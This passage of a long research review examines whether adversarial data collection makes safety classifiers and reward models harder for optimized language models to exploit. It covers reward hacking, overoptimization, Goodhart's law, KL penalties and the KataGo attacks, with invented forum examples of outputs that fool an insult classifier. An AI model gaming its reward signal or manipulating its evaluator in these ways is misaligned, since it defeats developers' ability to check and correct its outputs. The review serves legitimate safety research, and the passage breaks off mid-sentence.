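# Does adversarial data collection make a classifier a safer optimization target?

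## What is being asked, and what does it mean to optimize against a classifier?

A text classifier is a model that gives text a score for belonging to a class, such as "unsafe" or "insulting". Companies that run forums and chatbots use classifiers to catch harmful text before it reaches a reader. A developer can also train a language model to produce outputs that score well. The classifier's score is then an optimization target, meaning the number that a training or search procedure is meant to maximize. The language model that the procedure trains or steers is called the policy.

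Optimizing against a classifier tests it more severely than using it to moderate a forum. Most people who comment on a forum aren't thinking about the classifier. An optimization procedure selects text for its score, so if the classifier rates some unsafe texts as safe, the procedure tends to select those. One proposed remedy is adversarial data collection, in which people write examples meant to fool a classifier they can query, other people check the labels, and developers train on the results, often over several rounds. It is unclear whether the resulting classifier withstands optimization better than one trained on data that people gathered once, without a model to query. Few experiments test this directly, and most of the evidence comes from related work on language benchmarks, content filters and the reward models used to train chatbots.

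### How developers train a classifier

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, give it a final layer that outputs a single number p between 0 and 1, and adjust it on labelled examples. If the label y is 1 for unsafe text and 0 for safe text, the training loss for one example is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The loss is close to zero when p is near the correct label and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong one.

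*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier of this kind, built at Redwood Research to recognise story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors marked each snippet, a three-sentence passage plus one further sentence, as injurious, non-injurious or unsure. The researchers counted unsure cases as injurious to make the classifier cautious. Only about a tenth of the 166,210 initial training snippets described an injury, so the researchers repeated those snippets up to five times. A score of 0.3 from such a model therefore depends on the sample of texts, the labelling rule and the weighting, as well as on the snippet.

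A classifier makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that it marks as unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe text that it passes. False negatives matter most under optimization because the policy gets a good score for an unsafe output. False positives mainly steer the policy away from harmless text, which lowers the quality of its output.

### Four uses of the score

From here on, the reward is the classifier's score for "safe", so that higher is better.

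The mildest use is as a filter. A generator produces an output, and the system discards it and samples again if the score for "unsafe" exceeds a threshold. Ziegler and colleagues set their thresholds near 0.002, so they rejected any continuation that the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. A filter does not rank the outputs that pass.

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one that the classifier scores highest, so it favors outputs that the classifier overrates. Suppose that one output in 500 is an insult that the classifier mistakenly rates as more polite than anything else. Best-of-n sampling would select such an insult about 2% of the time with n = 10 and about 86% of the time with n = 1,000. The classifier's error rate is the same in both cases, but a larger sample is more likely to include one of its errors.

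A classifier can also steer decoding, the process by which a language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier on the beginnings of texts, each labelled by whether the whole text has the wanted attribute a. At every step they multiply the language model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's estimate that the finished text will have the attribute:

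P(next token | text so far, a) ∝ P(a | text so far + next token) × P(next token | text so far).

They then rescale the products to add up to 1. For example, after the text "Your argument is", the language model might give "garbage" a probability of 0.30 and "interesting" a probability of 0.10. If the classifier gives a 0.1 chance of a polite ending after "garbage" and a 0.9 chance after "interesting", the products are 0.03 and 0.09, so "interesting" becomes three times as likely as "garbage". To save computation, the method considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, groups such methods as classifier-guided decoding and includes one that adjusts probabilities using a toxicity score for each token. The classifier has to judge unfinished sentences, so both its mistakes on fragments and its mistakes on whole texts matter.

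The most demanding use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the score changes the policy's own parameters. The policy writes responses, the classifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. After thousands of such updates the policy can be far from where it began. Best-of-n, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out, searches only in the neighbourhood of the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning sets out from the result of the step before. The usual objective, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out in their survey of the field, is to maximize

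E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy π's response, and r(x, y) is the reward. E is the average over prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has shifted from that of the starting model π₀. The coefficient β sets how strongly this shift is penalized, and the second term is called the KL penalty.

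In practice, the algorithm calculates the penalty separately for each response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, subtract β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] from the reward. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a response, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the reward falls by 0.23. A response that the starting model would almost never write therefore needs a very high score to outweigh the penalty if the policy is to write it often.

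The policy that maximizes this objective exactly gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the starting model finds two responses equally likely, and one scores 0.9 and the other 0.4, the higher-scoring response becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other with β = 1 and about 150 times as likely with β = 0.1. Reinforcement learning and guided decoding can have the same target. If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and β is 1, the best policy is the same distribution that FUDGE aims at. Lowering β gives the classifier's probability more weight.

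### Proxy reward, gold reward and the gap between them

In all of these uses the classifier's score is a proxy reward, a learned number that approximates a better judgement called the gold reward. Ideally the gold reward is the verdict of careful human readers, but they are too expensive to consult for every output. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model, which labelled the training data for smaller proxy models and later scored the outputs that those proxies rated highly. Coste and colleagues did the same, and explain that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. The substitution makes experiments affordable, but it means that they measure how well a small network tracks a larger one that has its own errors.

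Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, usually after a period in which both rise. Reward hacking is the behaviour that causes it, in which the policy gets a high proxy reward through outputs that do not meet the intended goal. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) applies a stricter criterion, counting behaviour as hacking only if it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to coverage. In their account, strong optimization moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score follows superficial correlates of quality. If they are right, the choice of training data should matter a good deal.

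But better data can close only part of the gap. A policy rewarded for not insulting anyone might learn to answer every question with "Thank you for your comment." The classifier correctly scores this reply as not insulting, but the reply is useless. More adversarial rounds on insults would not change that score, and they shouldn't. The developer needs another term in the reward, or a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a model that gives real answers.

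### Classifiers and preference reward models

Much of the evidence on overoptimization concerns a close relative of the classifier, the reward model trained on preference pairs. Its training data consist of a prompt x, a response y₁ that an annotator preferred and a response y₂ that the annotator rejected. The standard loss, named after Bradley and Terry and given in this form by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, is

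−log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)),

where R is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead of the rejected one.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. A preference score of zero therefore has no meaning by itself, and a developer who wants to use such a model as a filter has to calibrate a threshold separately. A single insult that scores as polite is enough to show that a classifier is wrong, but for a reward model, as Bukharin and colleagues note, an attacker needs a pair of responses that the model ranks in the wrong order.

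Gao and colleagues describe overoptimization as a hazard of fixed learned models in general, including discriminators (classifiers) and reward models, so it should appear in both. Its size may well differ, because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a preference score has no upper limit. A policy that already scores 0.99 on a classifier therefore has almost nothing to gain from more extreme outputs. That protection disappears if the developer uses the classifier's raw output before conversion to a probability, because the raw output has no upper limit either.

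### Four ways of gathering the training data

To see how the ways of gathering data differ, suppose a forum wants a classifier for insults and plans to use its score as the reward for a policy that drafts replies to comments.

To collect *static data*, the forum pays people to label a sample of old comments once. No annotator interacts with a model. The training set then includes "You're an idiot," labeled as an insult, and "Thanks, that fixed it," labeled as harmless. A classifier can label most of these comments correctly using a short list of rude words.

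In adversarial data collection against a fixed model, annotators type comments into a page that shows the classifier's score and try to produce mistakes. One writes "I've owned houseplants with more going on upstairs", which scores as polite, and another writes "I felt like such an idiot, thanks for your patience", which scores as an insult. Both comments go into the training set with the correct label. But the model doesn't change during collection, so the houseplant trick still works on the last day, and annotators who are paid per success have an incentive to submit many versions of it.

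*Dynamic adversarial data.* The forum retrains the classifier after each round, and annotators then write against the new version. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, used this procedure for a task in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Their writers saw the model's prediction after each sentence and earned a bonus for every one that fooled it and survived a label check. At least three other workers then labelled the sentence without seeing the writer's answer. If they disagreed, two more joined, and the sentence stayed only if four of the five agreed. After each round, the researchers trained the model further on everything collected so far. On the forum, houseplants no longer fool the classifier after round one, so the annotators move on to mock praise ("How brave of you to post this at your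 level"), and once that fails, to something else. Wallace and colleagues use "static model" for adversarial writing against a fixed model, and "no model" for what is called static data above.

To collect *on-policy data*, the forum samples replies from the reply-writing policy as it trains and has people label them. No one tries to fool the classifier, but training moves the policy toward whatever replies score well. The samples might include "Only a fool would ask this. Wonderful question! Wonderful question! Have a wonderful day!", because the repeated pleasantries happen to outweigh the insult in the score. An annotator trying to write a clever insult would probably never think of it. The data reflect how this policy writes when it is sampled, so they quickly become outdated as training changes the policy. Replies sampled before optimization began do not count as on-policy data, even though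 they come from the same model.

### What "safer" could mean

A classifier can be a safer target than another in at least four senses, and researchers measure them in different ways.

Adversarial data collection can lead to a higher gold reward at equal optimization. To test this, the experimenter optimizes one policy against each classifier, equally hard, and compares their gold rewards. Matching the amount of optimization is simple when both runs use best-of-n with the same n, but not when they use different methods. A common measure is the KL divergence from the starting policy, which for best-of-n is at most about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods this way, since reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. A policy can also drift in ways that don't affect the reward, or change its behaviour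 greatly through a small, well-aimed shift.

A safer target can allow more training steps before proxy and gold reward diverge. Bukharin and colleagues say the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness is how long it takes for reward hacking to begin. They add that human evaluation is expensive and easily misses small failures. The number of steps also depends on how fast the policy learns, so a classifier that gives nearly the same score to everything would delay the divergence simply because the policy learns little from it.

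Adversarial data collection can make a classifier's failures harder to find. Ziegler and colleagues measured this by timing how long contractors needed to write an injurious continuation that the team's classifier failed to flag. That time depends on the particular attackers and their tools, and it can't be converted into a number of reinforcement learning steps.

A classifier's failures can also be milder. In the same study, a researcher rated successful attacks from 1 to 10 for how severe and how certain the injury was, without knowing which classifier each attack had fooled. Missing a sentence that hints a character's father has died is less serious than missing one in which somebody loses a hand.

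A classifier can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others. Ziegler and colleagues found that adversarial training made failures slower to find and somewhat milder, but did not change the already very low error rate on ordinary outputs. Similarly, a classifier might take human attackers twice the effort to fool and still have a weakness, such as the repeated pleasantries, that a policy reaches in its first hundred updates. Or it might withstand more training before it fails, but then fail more severely. Experiments with human attackers mostly report how hard failures are to find and how severe they are, while experiments with reinforcement learning mostly report gold reward and when divergence begins, so a good result in one kind of experiment is only indirect evidence for the other.

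## Why might adversarial rounds help, and why might they fall short?

Adversarial rounds might help because annotators who try to fool a classifier and procedures that optimize a policy against it both find texts that it scores wrongly. If the annotators find an unsafe text first, the developer can label it correctly and retrain the classifier, so the policy is no longer rewarded for producing it. The rounds might fall short if annotators and policies find different texts, or if retraining removes many of the classifier's errors but leaves those that produce the highest rewards.

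### Finding the errors before the policy does

Bukharin and colleagues trace the idea to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 proposed adversarial reward functions as a defence against reward hacking. An ordinary reward function stays fixed while a policy tries one output after another. Amodei and colleagues suggested making the reward function a system of its own, which would search for cases that earn a high reward but that a human would label as bad. They did not build such a system, and Bukharin and colleagues think that relying on human annotators in this way would be expensive and difficult.

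*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes the same demand of learned rewards in general. It argues that if one neural network defines the reward and another maximizes it, the second is rewarded for finding and exploiting any error in the first. It compares these errors to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network misclassify. Proxies therefore "must become more robust to optimizers", and developers should test them regularly for loopholes. Human-written attacks are only one possible way to make proxies more robust. The paper also suggests simulated data, new architectures, better training losses and mathematical certificates of robustness.

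A formal argument also supports repeated rounds. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) model a process in which the developer trains each new classifier on the original data plus the errors that annotators found in all earlier versions. They assume ideal annotators, who return a fair sample of everything the current classifier gets wrong. If training also fits the data perfectly, and a perfect classifier exists, no two classifiers make the same error. At most 1/α classifiers can then have an error rate above α. For example, at most 100 can be wrong more than 1% of the time. A majority vote of three classifiers is never wrong, because at most one of them misclassifies any given text.

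Real training fits data only approximately, which weakens the result a good deal. Suppose training always comes within ε of the lowest possible error rate on the data it receives. Shirali and colleagues show that three rounds and a majority vote reduce the error to the order of ε², provided the original data resemble the texts of interest. If ε is 5%, ε² is 0.25%. But they also construct cases in which further rounds never get below that order, because training on new examples undoes some of what the classifier learned from earlier ones. Their simulations on two popular datasets suggest such stalls can occur in practice.

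Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR AI connected robustness to optimization most directly, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay distinguishes a main AI system from the helper systems that developers use to train or check it. A reward model is a helper whose score the main system learns to maximize, so the training objective rewards the main system for exploiting the helper. Gleave rates the risk of exploitation as high for reward models but only low to medium for imitation learning, because a system that copies demonstrations isn't rewarded for fooling a helper.

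The essay's most striking evidence comes from the board game Go. Gleave's team trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The adversary used less than 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Starting from random play, an adversary could win decisively after 0.3% as much training time as KataGo had received, or 6% against a hardened version. Hardening made the attack take about twenty times as much training but didn't prevent it. The team's first attack failed once KataGo searched even 32 positions, but a later one still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million. KataGo is not a text classifier, and it wasn't being used as a reward. Still, adversarial rounds could plausibly work out the same way, with each repair increasing the computation needed for the next attack, but an optimizer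 with enough computation still succeeding.

Gleave estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, and preferred methods that keep working even when a helper model is vulnerable.

### Does the classifier need to be right everywhere?

A commenter on Gleave's essay objected that a reward model doesn't need this kind of robustness. If people keep collecting on-policy data, any exploit the policy starts to use appears in the outputs they label, and the next version of the reward model scores it correctly. The reward model then needs to be accurate only on text the current policy writes. On this view, poor robustness just means that training needs more labels, and the commenter expected the number of extra labels to fall as models improve.

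The reply accepted the mechanism but questioned how many labels it would require. If one correction also fixes related exploits, the number of labels might grow linearly. If people have to correct most exploits individually, it might grow exponentially, and the developer might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly. The reply added that deliberate adversarial training, with practical amounts of computation, had left models vulnerable, and that there was no reason to expect accidental adversarial training to do better.

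The objection is strong when people label the policy's own outputs throughout training. It is weaker when a developer runs several adversarial rounds, freezes the classifier and only then starts to optimize, because nobody corrects the errors that the policy finds later. The commenter also limited the argument to settings where a single failure does little harm. If one very bad output can cause a disaster, a classifier that never passes such an output would be a valuable filter, however well ongoing labelling works on average.

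### Where people search and where policies end up

Human annotators attack the classifier with text that a person would think to write. On the forum from the earlier example, that would include sarcasm, mock praise and remarks about houseplants. Annotators also need other people to agree that the text is an insult, which favours examples with a recognizable point. Training the policy requires no such agreement, so it can lead to outputs such as the repeated pleasantries. Wang and colleagues and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) both attribute the danger to outputs that were rare or absent in the training data. Adding human attacks makes some kinds of text less rare, but not text that no person would write.

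Adversarial rounds with human annotators may miss inputs such as gibberish. Gleave notes that reward models for language still gave gibberish high scores after repeated collection of new labels, so developers needed a KL penalty to keep the policy away from it. An annotator who earns a bonus for convincing insults has little reason to submit gibberish. A trained attacker model might find it, but using one is a different method from asking people.

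The benefit of adversarial rounds therefore depends largely on how far each correction generalizes. If the classifier missed the houseplant remark because it relied on a list of rude words, retraining might teach it to detect what a sentence implies about the reader, and it would then catch thousands of insults that no one has written yet. Or it might only learn to associate houseplants with insults, in which case it would catch this remark but also flag harmless sentences about houseplants. Annotators would report that the houseplant trick had stopped working in both cases, so that report alone wouldn't show how far the correction had generalized.

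### Which Goodhart effects can new data repair?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and adversarial data would help with some much more than with others.

In the *regressional* kind, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Suppose that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. An output that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount the score. Both can be true, because discounting corrects the estimate of quality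 but doesn't remove the noise. In this example, harder selection still raises expected quality, but only half as much as it raises the score.

Adversarial rounds are a poor remedy for label noise, particularly when it comes from annotators who disagree about what counts as an insult. A mislabelled text looks like a classifier error, so a search for errors collects it. Shirali and colleagues show that with noisy labels, the collected data concentrate on mislabelled cases and become less representative of the texts the developer cares about.

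*Extremal* Goodhart fits the repeated pleasantries better. Here selection pushes outputs into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The developer may have learned too simple a rule from a limited range of data, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge gives false readings above the speed it was built for. On the forum, a comment with one "have a wonderful day" is usually friendly, and a classifier might extend that pattern to a reply with twelve. New examples can fix either problem if they come from the region that optimization reaches. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal kind as hard to anticipate because it involves extrapolation. Annotators have to extrapolate in the same way if they write their attacks before the policy is trained.

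Human adversaries are most likely to help against *causal* Goodhart, in which a feature correlates with the goal without causing it. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. On the forum, courteous people say "thanks" and also avoid insults, but adding "thanks" to an insult doesn't make it harmless. Annotators easily think of this trick, and once the data contain many insults with "thanks" added, the classifier can no longer rely on the word.

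In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. A policy under ordinary training is a borderline case. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "non-causal cobra effect", named after a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. In this effect, a regulator changes the agent's goal to match the metric, and the agent's selection pressure then causes extremal effects or worsens regressional ones. Training a policy on a classifier's score is close to this, and data that repair the underlying extremal errors should help. A policy that deliberately manipulated the classifier would be harder to deal with, since it could look for whatever the last round missed. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might no longer hold once models could.

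### Rarer errors or lower scores?

Adversarial rounds can reduce the number of exploits, and can also lower the scores of those that remain. These two changes have very different effects on a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the optimal policy as the starting model (the prior) updated on the reward (the evidence). *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, shows that the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities under the optimal policy is their ratio under the starting model multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

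Suppose that the starting model writes only two kinds of output. Exploits have a total probability of p, good answers make up the rest, and every exploit scores D higher than every good answer. At the optimum, the odds of an exploit are

p/(1 − p) × exp(D/β).

With β = 0.1 and D = 1, the exponential factor is about 22,000. The table compares the resulting share of exploits with the shares for D = 0.5 and for best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, where an exploit is chosen whenever the sample contains one.

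| Starting probability p | Optimum, D = 1 | Optimum, D = 0.5 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 69% | 1.5% | 10% |
| 0.00001 | 18% | 0.15% | 1% |

Suppose that adversarial rounds remove 99% of the exploits, measured by starting probability, but miss the highest-scoring ones. Then p falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 and D stays at 1, so exploits still make up 18% of the policy's output. Halving D instead, and leaving p at 0.001, would lower their share to 13%. In general, a rise in D of β times the natural logarithm of 10, only 0.23 here, cancels a tenfold fall in p. For this kind of optimization, lowering the scores of the remaining errors reduces exploitation more than making errors rarer.

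With best-of-1,000, by contrast, a tenfold fall in p cuts the share of exploits nearly tenfold once exploits are rare, but lowering D doesn't help as long as the exploit still scores highest. A larger n undoes the gain from rarity. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n sampling suffers from reward hacking when n is large, although a well-chosen n can be optimal if the starting model produces good responses often enough. The same classifier could therefore be a tolerable target for best-of-n and a bad one for reinforcement learning.

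The example overstates the danger in one respect, because real training may stop well short of the optimum. If p is 0.00001, a run that samples 50,000 responses from the starting model has only about a 39% chance of producing at least one exploit, and the algorithm can't directly reinforce an output it never samples. The low chance of sampling an exploit offers less protection if gradual changes to the policy make exploits more likely.

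Adversarial rounds that only lower an exploit's score from excellent to mediocre may replace reward hacking with slow progress. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad output can slow training even if its score is too low to cause reward hacking. If the score is above the policy's starting average but below the best output's score, the policy can stall near the bad output before it finds anything better.

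The form of the reward also limits D. If the reward is the classifier's probability of "safe" and good answers score 0.9, an exploit can score at most 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.001, exploits then make up only about 0.3% of the output at the optimum. Reducing β to 0.01 raises their share back to 96%. If the classifier wrongly scores good answers at 0.3, D can reach 0.7, and exploits would make up about half the output even with β = 0.1. Correcting false positives can therefore also make a classifier a safer target.

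That limit disappears if the reward is the classifier's raw output, or logit. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9999 correspond to logits of about 2.2 and 9.2, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 7. With β = 0.1, almost all outputs are then exploits.

A developer can also cap the reward, so that every output above a threshold gets the same score. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the share of accepted outputs that are exploits is then the same at the optimum as in the starting model. D is zero, and making exploits ten times rarer also makes them ten times rarer in the final policy. The paper applies this result to each prompt separately, but in actual training all prompts share one network, which can suppress or amplify reward hacking. A cap also removes any incentive to improve an output that already passes.

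### What heavy-tailed errors would change

So far D has been a fixed number, but the errors of a classifier or reward model vary in size. How much a KL penalty can protect depends partly on how quickly large errors become rare, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law appears only in a very weak form. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases.

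*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for policies under a KL penalty. If errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning their tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, without gaining any real quality. These policies almost always behave normally but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous error.

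Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for any t above 1. A policy that raises the chance of an error above 10,000 to one in a thousand gains at least 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.02. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, it also gains at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003. If errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.02 can't raise the average error by more than 0.2.

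Adversarial rounds would offer little protection in the heavy-tailed case. Even if annotators removed nearly every error that people or policies commonly reach, one rare, extreme error would be enough to cause failure. Bounding the reward is more dependable, and Kwa and colleagues note that it prevents this failure. A classifier's probability output is already bounded, so the tail matters mainly if the developer optimizes the logit.

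The available measurements are fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked approximately normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also used an automated attack to search for high-scoring strings. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. They could not search all the possible strings, which number more than 10²⁰⁰⁰, so a stronger search might still find extreme errors.

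Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true quality if quality has no upper limit, both quality and error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and suggest that its failure explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. In one of their examples, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad outputs without error, but its errors on middling outputs have a standard deviation of 2. A very good output then needs a quality of 10 to score 10, which is far less likely than a middling output with a quality of 1 and an error of 9. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to middling outputs, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. Adversarial annotators can help here if they find the types of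 text on which the classifier is least reliable, and if the policy's highest-scoring outputs are of those types.

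## How can one tell whether a classifier is a safe target?

The most reliable way to tell whether a classifier is a safe target is to optimize a policy against it and have careful people judge the outputs at every stage. Because this is expensive, researchers use cheaper substitutes. Some replace the people with a large model. Others measure the classifier's accuracy on a test set, test how well it resists attackers, or check whether a second model agrees with it.

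### Replacing the human with a large model

Gao and colleagues introduced this method in 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. A policy wrote two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters scored both. The researchers marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The 6-billion-parameter model also scored the outputs, and its score was the gold reward.

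They plotted both scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. The proxy reward kept rising, roughly in proportion to d. The gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. Two formulas describe its average:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers estimated α and β from the data, separately for each method. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) In best-of-n sampling, α is the initial slope, or how much gold reward each unit of d adds before the proxy's errors matter. β sets how fast that gain shrinks as d grows. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, so adversarial rounds should lower β if they repair errors far from ordinary text. The reinforcement learning formula gives an infinite slope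 at d = 0, so it can't hold for the first steps.

Suppose that α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gold reward peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The KL divergence there is 4, which takes an n of about 147. The peak reward is α²/4β = 0.8, and by n = 1,000 the reward has fallen to 0.76. Halving β would double the peak reward and move the peak to a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million samples per prompt. In reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), which can be very sensitive to β. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.2, the peak is at a divergence of about 20, and lowering β by a tenth moves it to 35.

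The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies did better. As they grew, β fell smoothly. In reinforcement learning α stayed nearly constant, so the gain there came from withstanding more optimization. More data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that number the proxies barely beat chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

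Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give one for the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reaches. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. This peak grew in line with the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise it by about 12%.

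They also prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed gold rewards, the gain is at most of the order of √(log M), however far the policy moves from its starting point. The proof assumes that whoever chooses the responses to compare knows nothing about their gold rewards. Adversarial annotators choose texts because the classifier gets them wrong, so the limit may not apply to their data. The formula is still useful for judging how much such data help. Under it, returns on ordinary labels diminish so quickly that adversarial data that raised the peak by 12% could help as much as a tenfold increase in ordinary labels.

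Later researchers have used the gold-reward method to compare remedies, including reward models hardened by automated attacks and the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report the same decline for methods such as direct preference optimization, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, describes a reinforcement learning run in which the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01, so a developer can't assume that a level of divergence that was harmless in one setting will be harmless in another. Averages can also mislead a developer. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that they miss disagreements among the highest-scoring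 outputs, which influence the policy most.

The gold model's scores are also flawed, as one of Gao and colleagues' examples shows. The prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, best-of-n sampling chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes and the damage they do to passing vehicles, which a human reader would call a failure but the gold model scored higher, at 0.55.

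### Does accuracy on a test set predict the outcome?

Measuring accuracy takes far less work than running an optimization, but plain accuracy can mislead even when nothing is optimized against the classifier, because unsafe texts are usually rare. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) describes a set of tornado forecasts from 1884 that were 96.6% correct, though forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

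Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on test data withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Later results are less encouraging. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. For each pair they calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

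One measure of whether a classifier is a safe target is the gain in gold reward from optimizing the classifier as a proxy, divided by the gain from optimizing the gold model itself, with both gains measured from the same starting point.

A ratio of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative ratio means that the policy ended up worse than it began. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But under heavy best-of-n optimization, some proxies showed almost no drop in gold reward, while others of similar accuracy showed a clear one.

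*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.87, across 113 reward models, between scores on its benchmark and the results of best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The relationship was much weaker in 17 PPO runs. Low-scoring reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring between about 50 and 68 produced similarly good ones. Some of the top-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training a good policy.

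Even a correlation of 0.87 does not guarantee anything about a particular choice. By Viola's calculation, only a correlation of about 0.987 or more can rule out the largest possible loss with 113 candidates, though the typical loss is probably much smaller. The relationship may also reverse among the best models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies they trained.

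Part of the problem is how researchers build the tests. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kind of test best predicts overoptimization. They took 14 open reward models for mathematics, where a correct final answer can serve as the gold reward. For each one they ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 1,024 on 500 problems, fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to the proxy reward and the gold reward, and calculated

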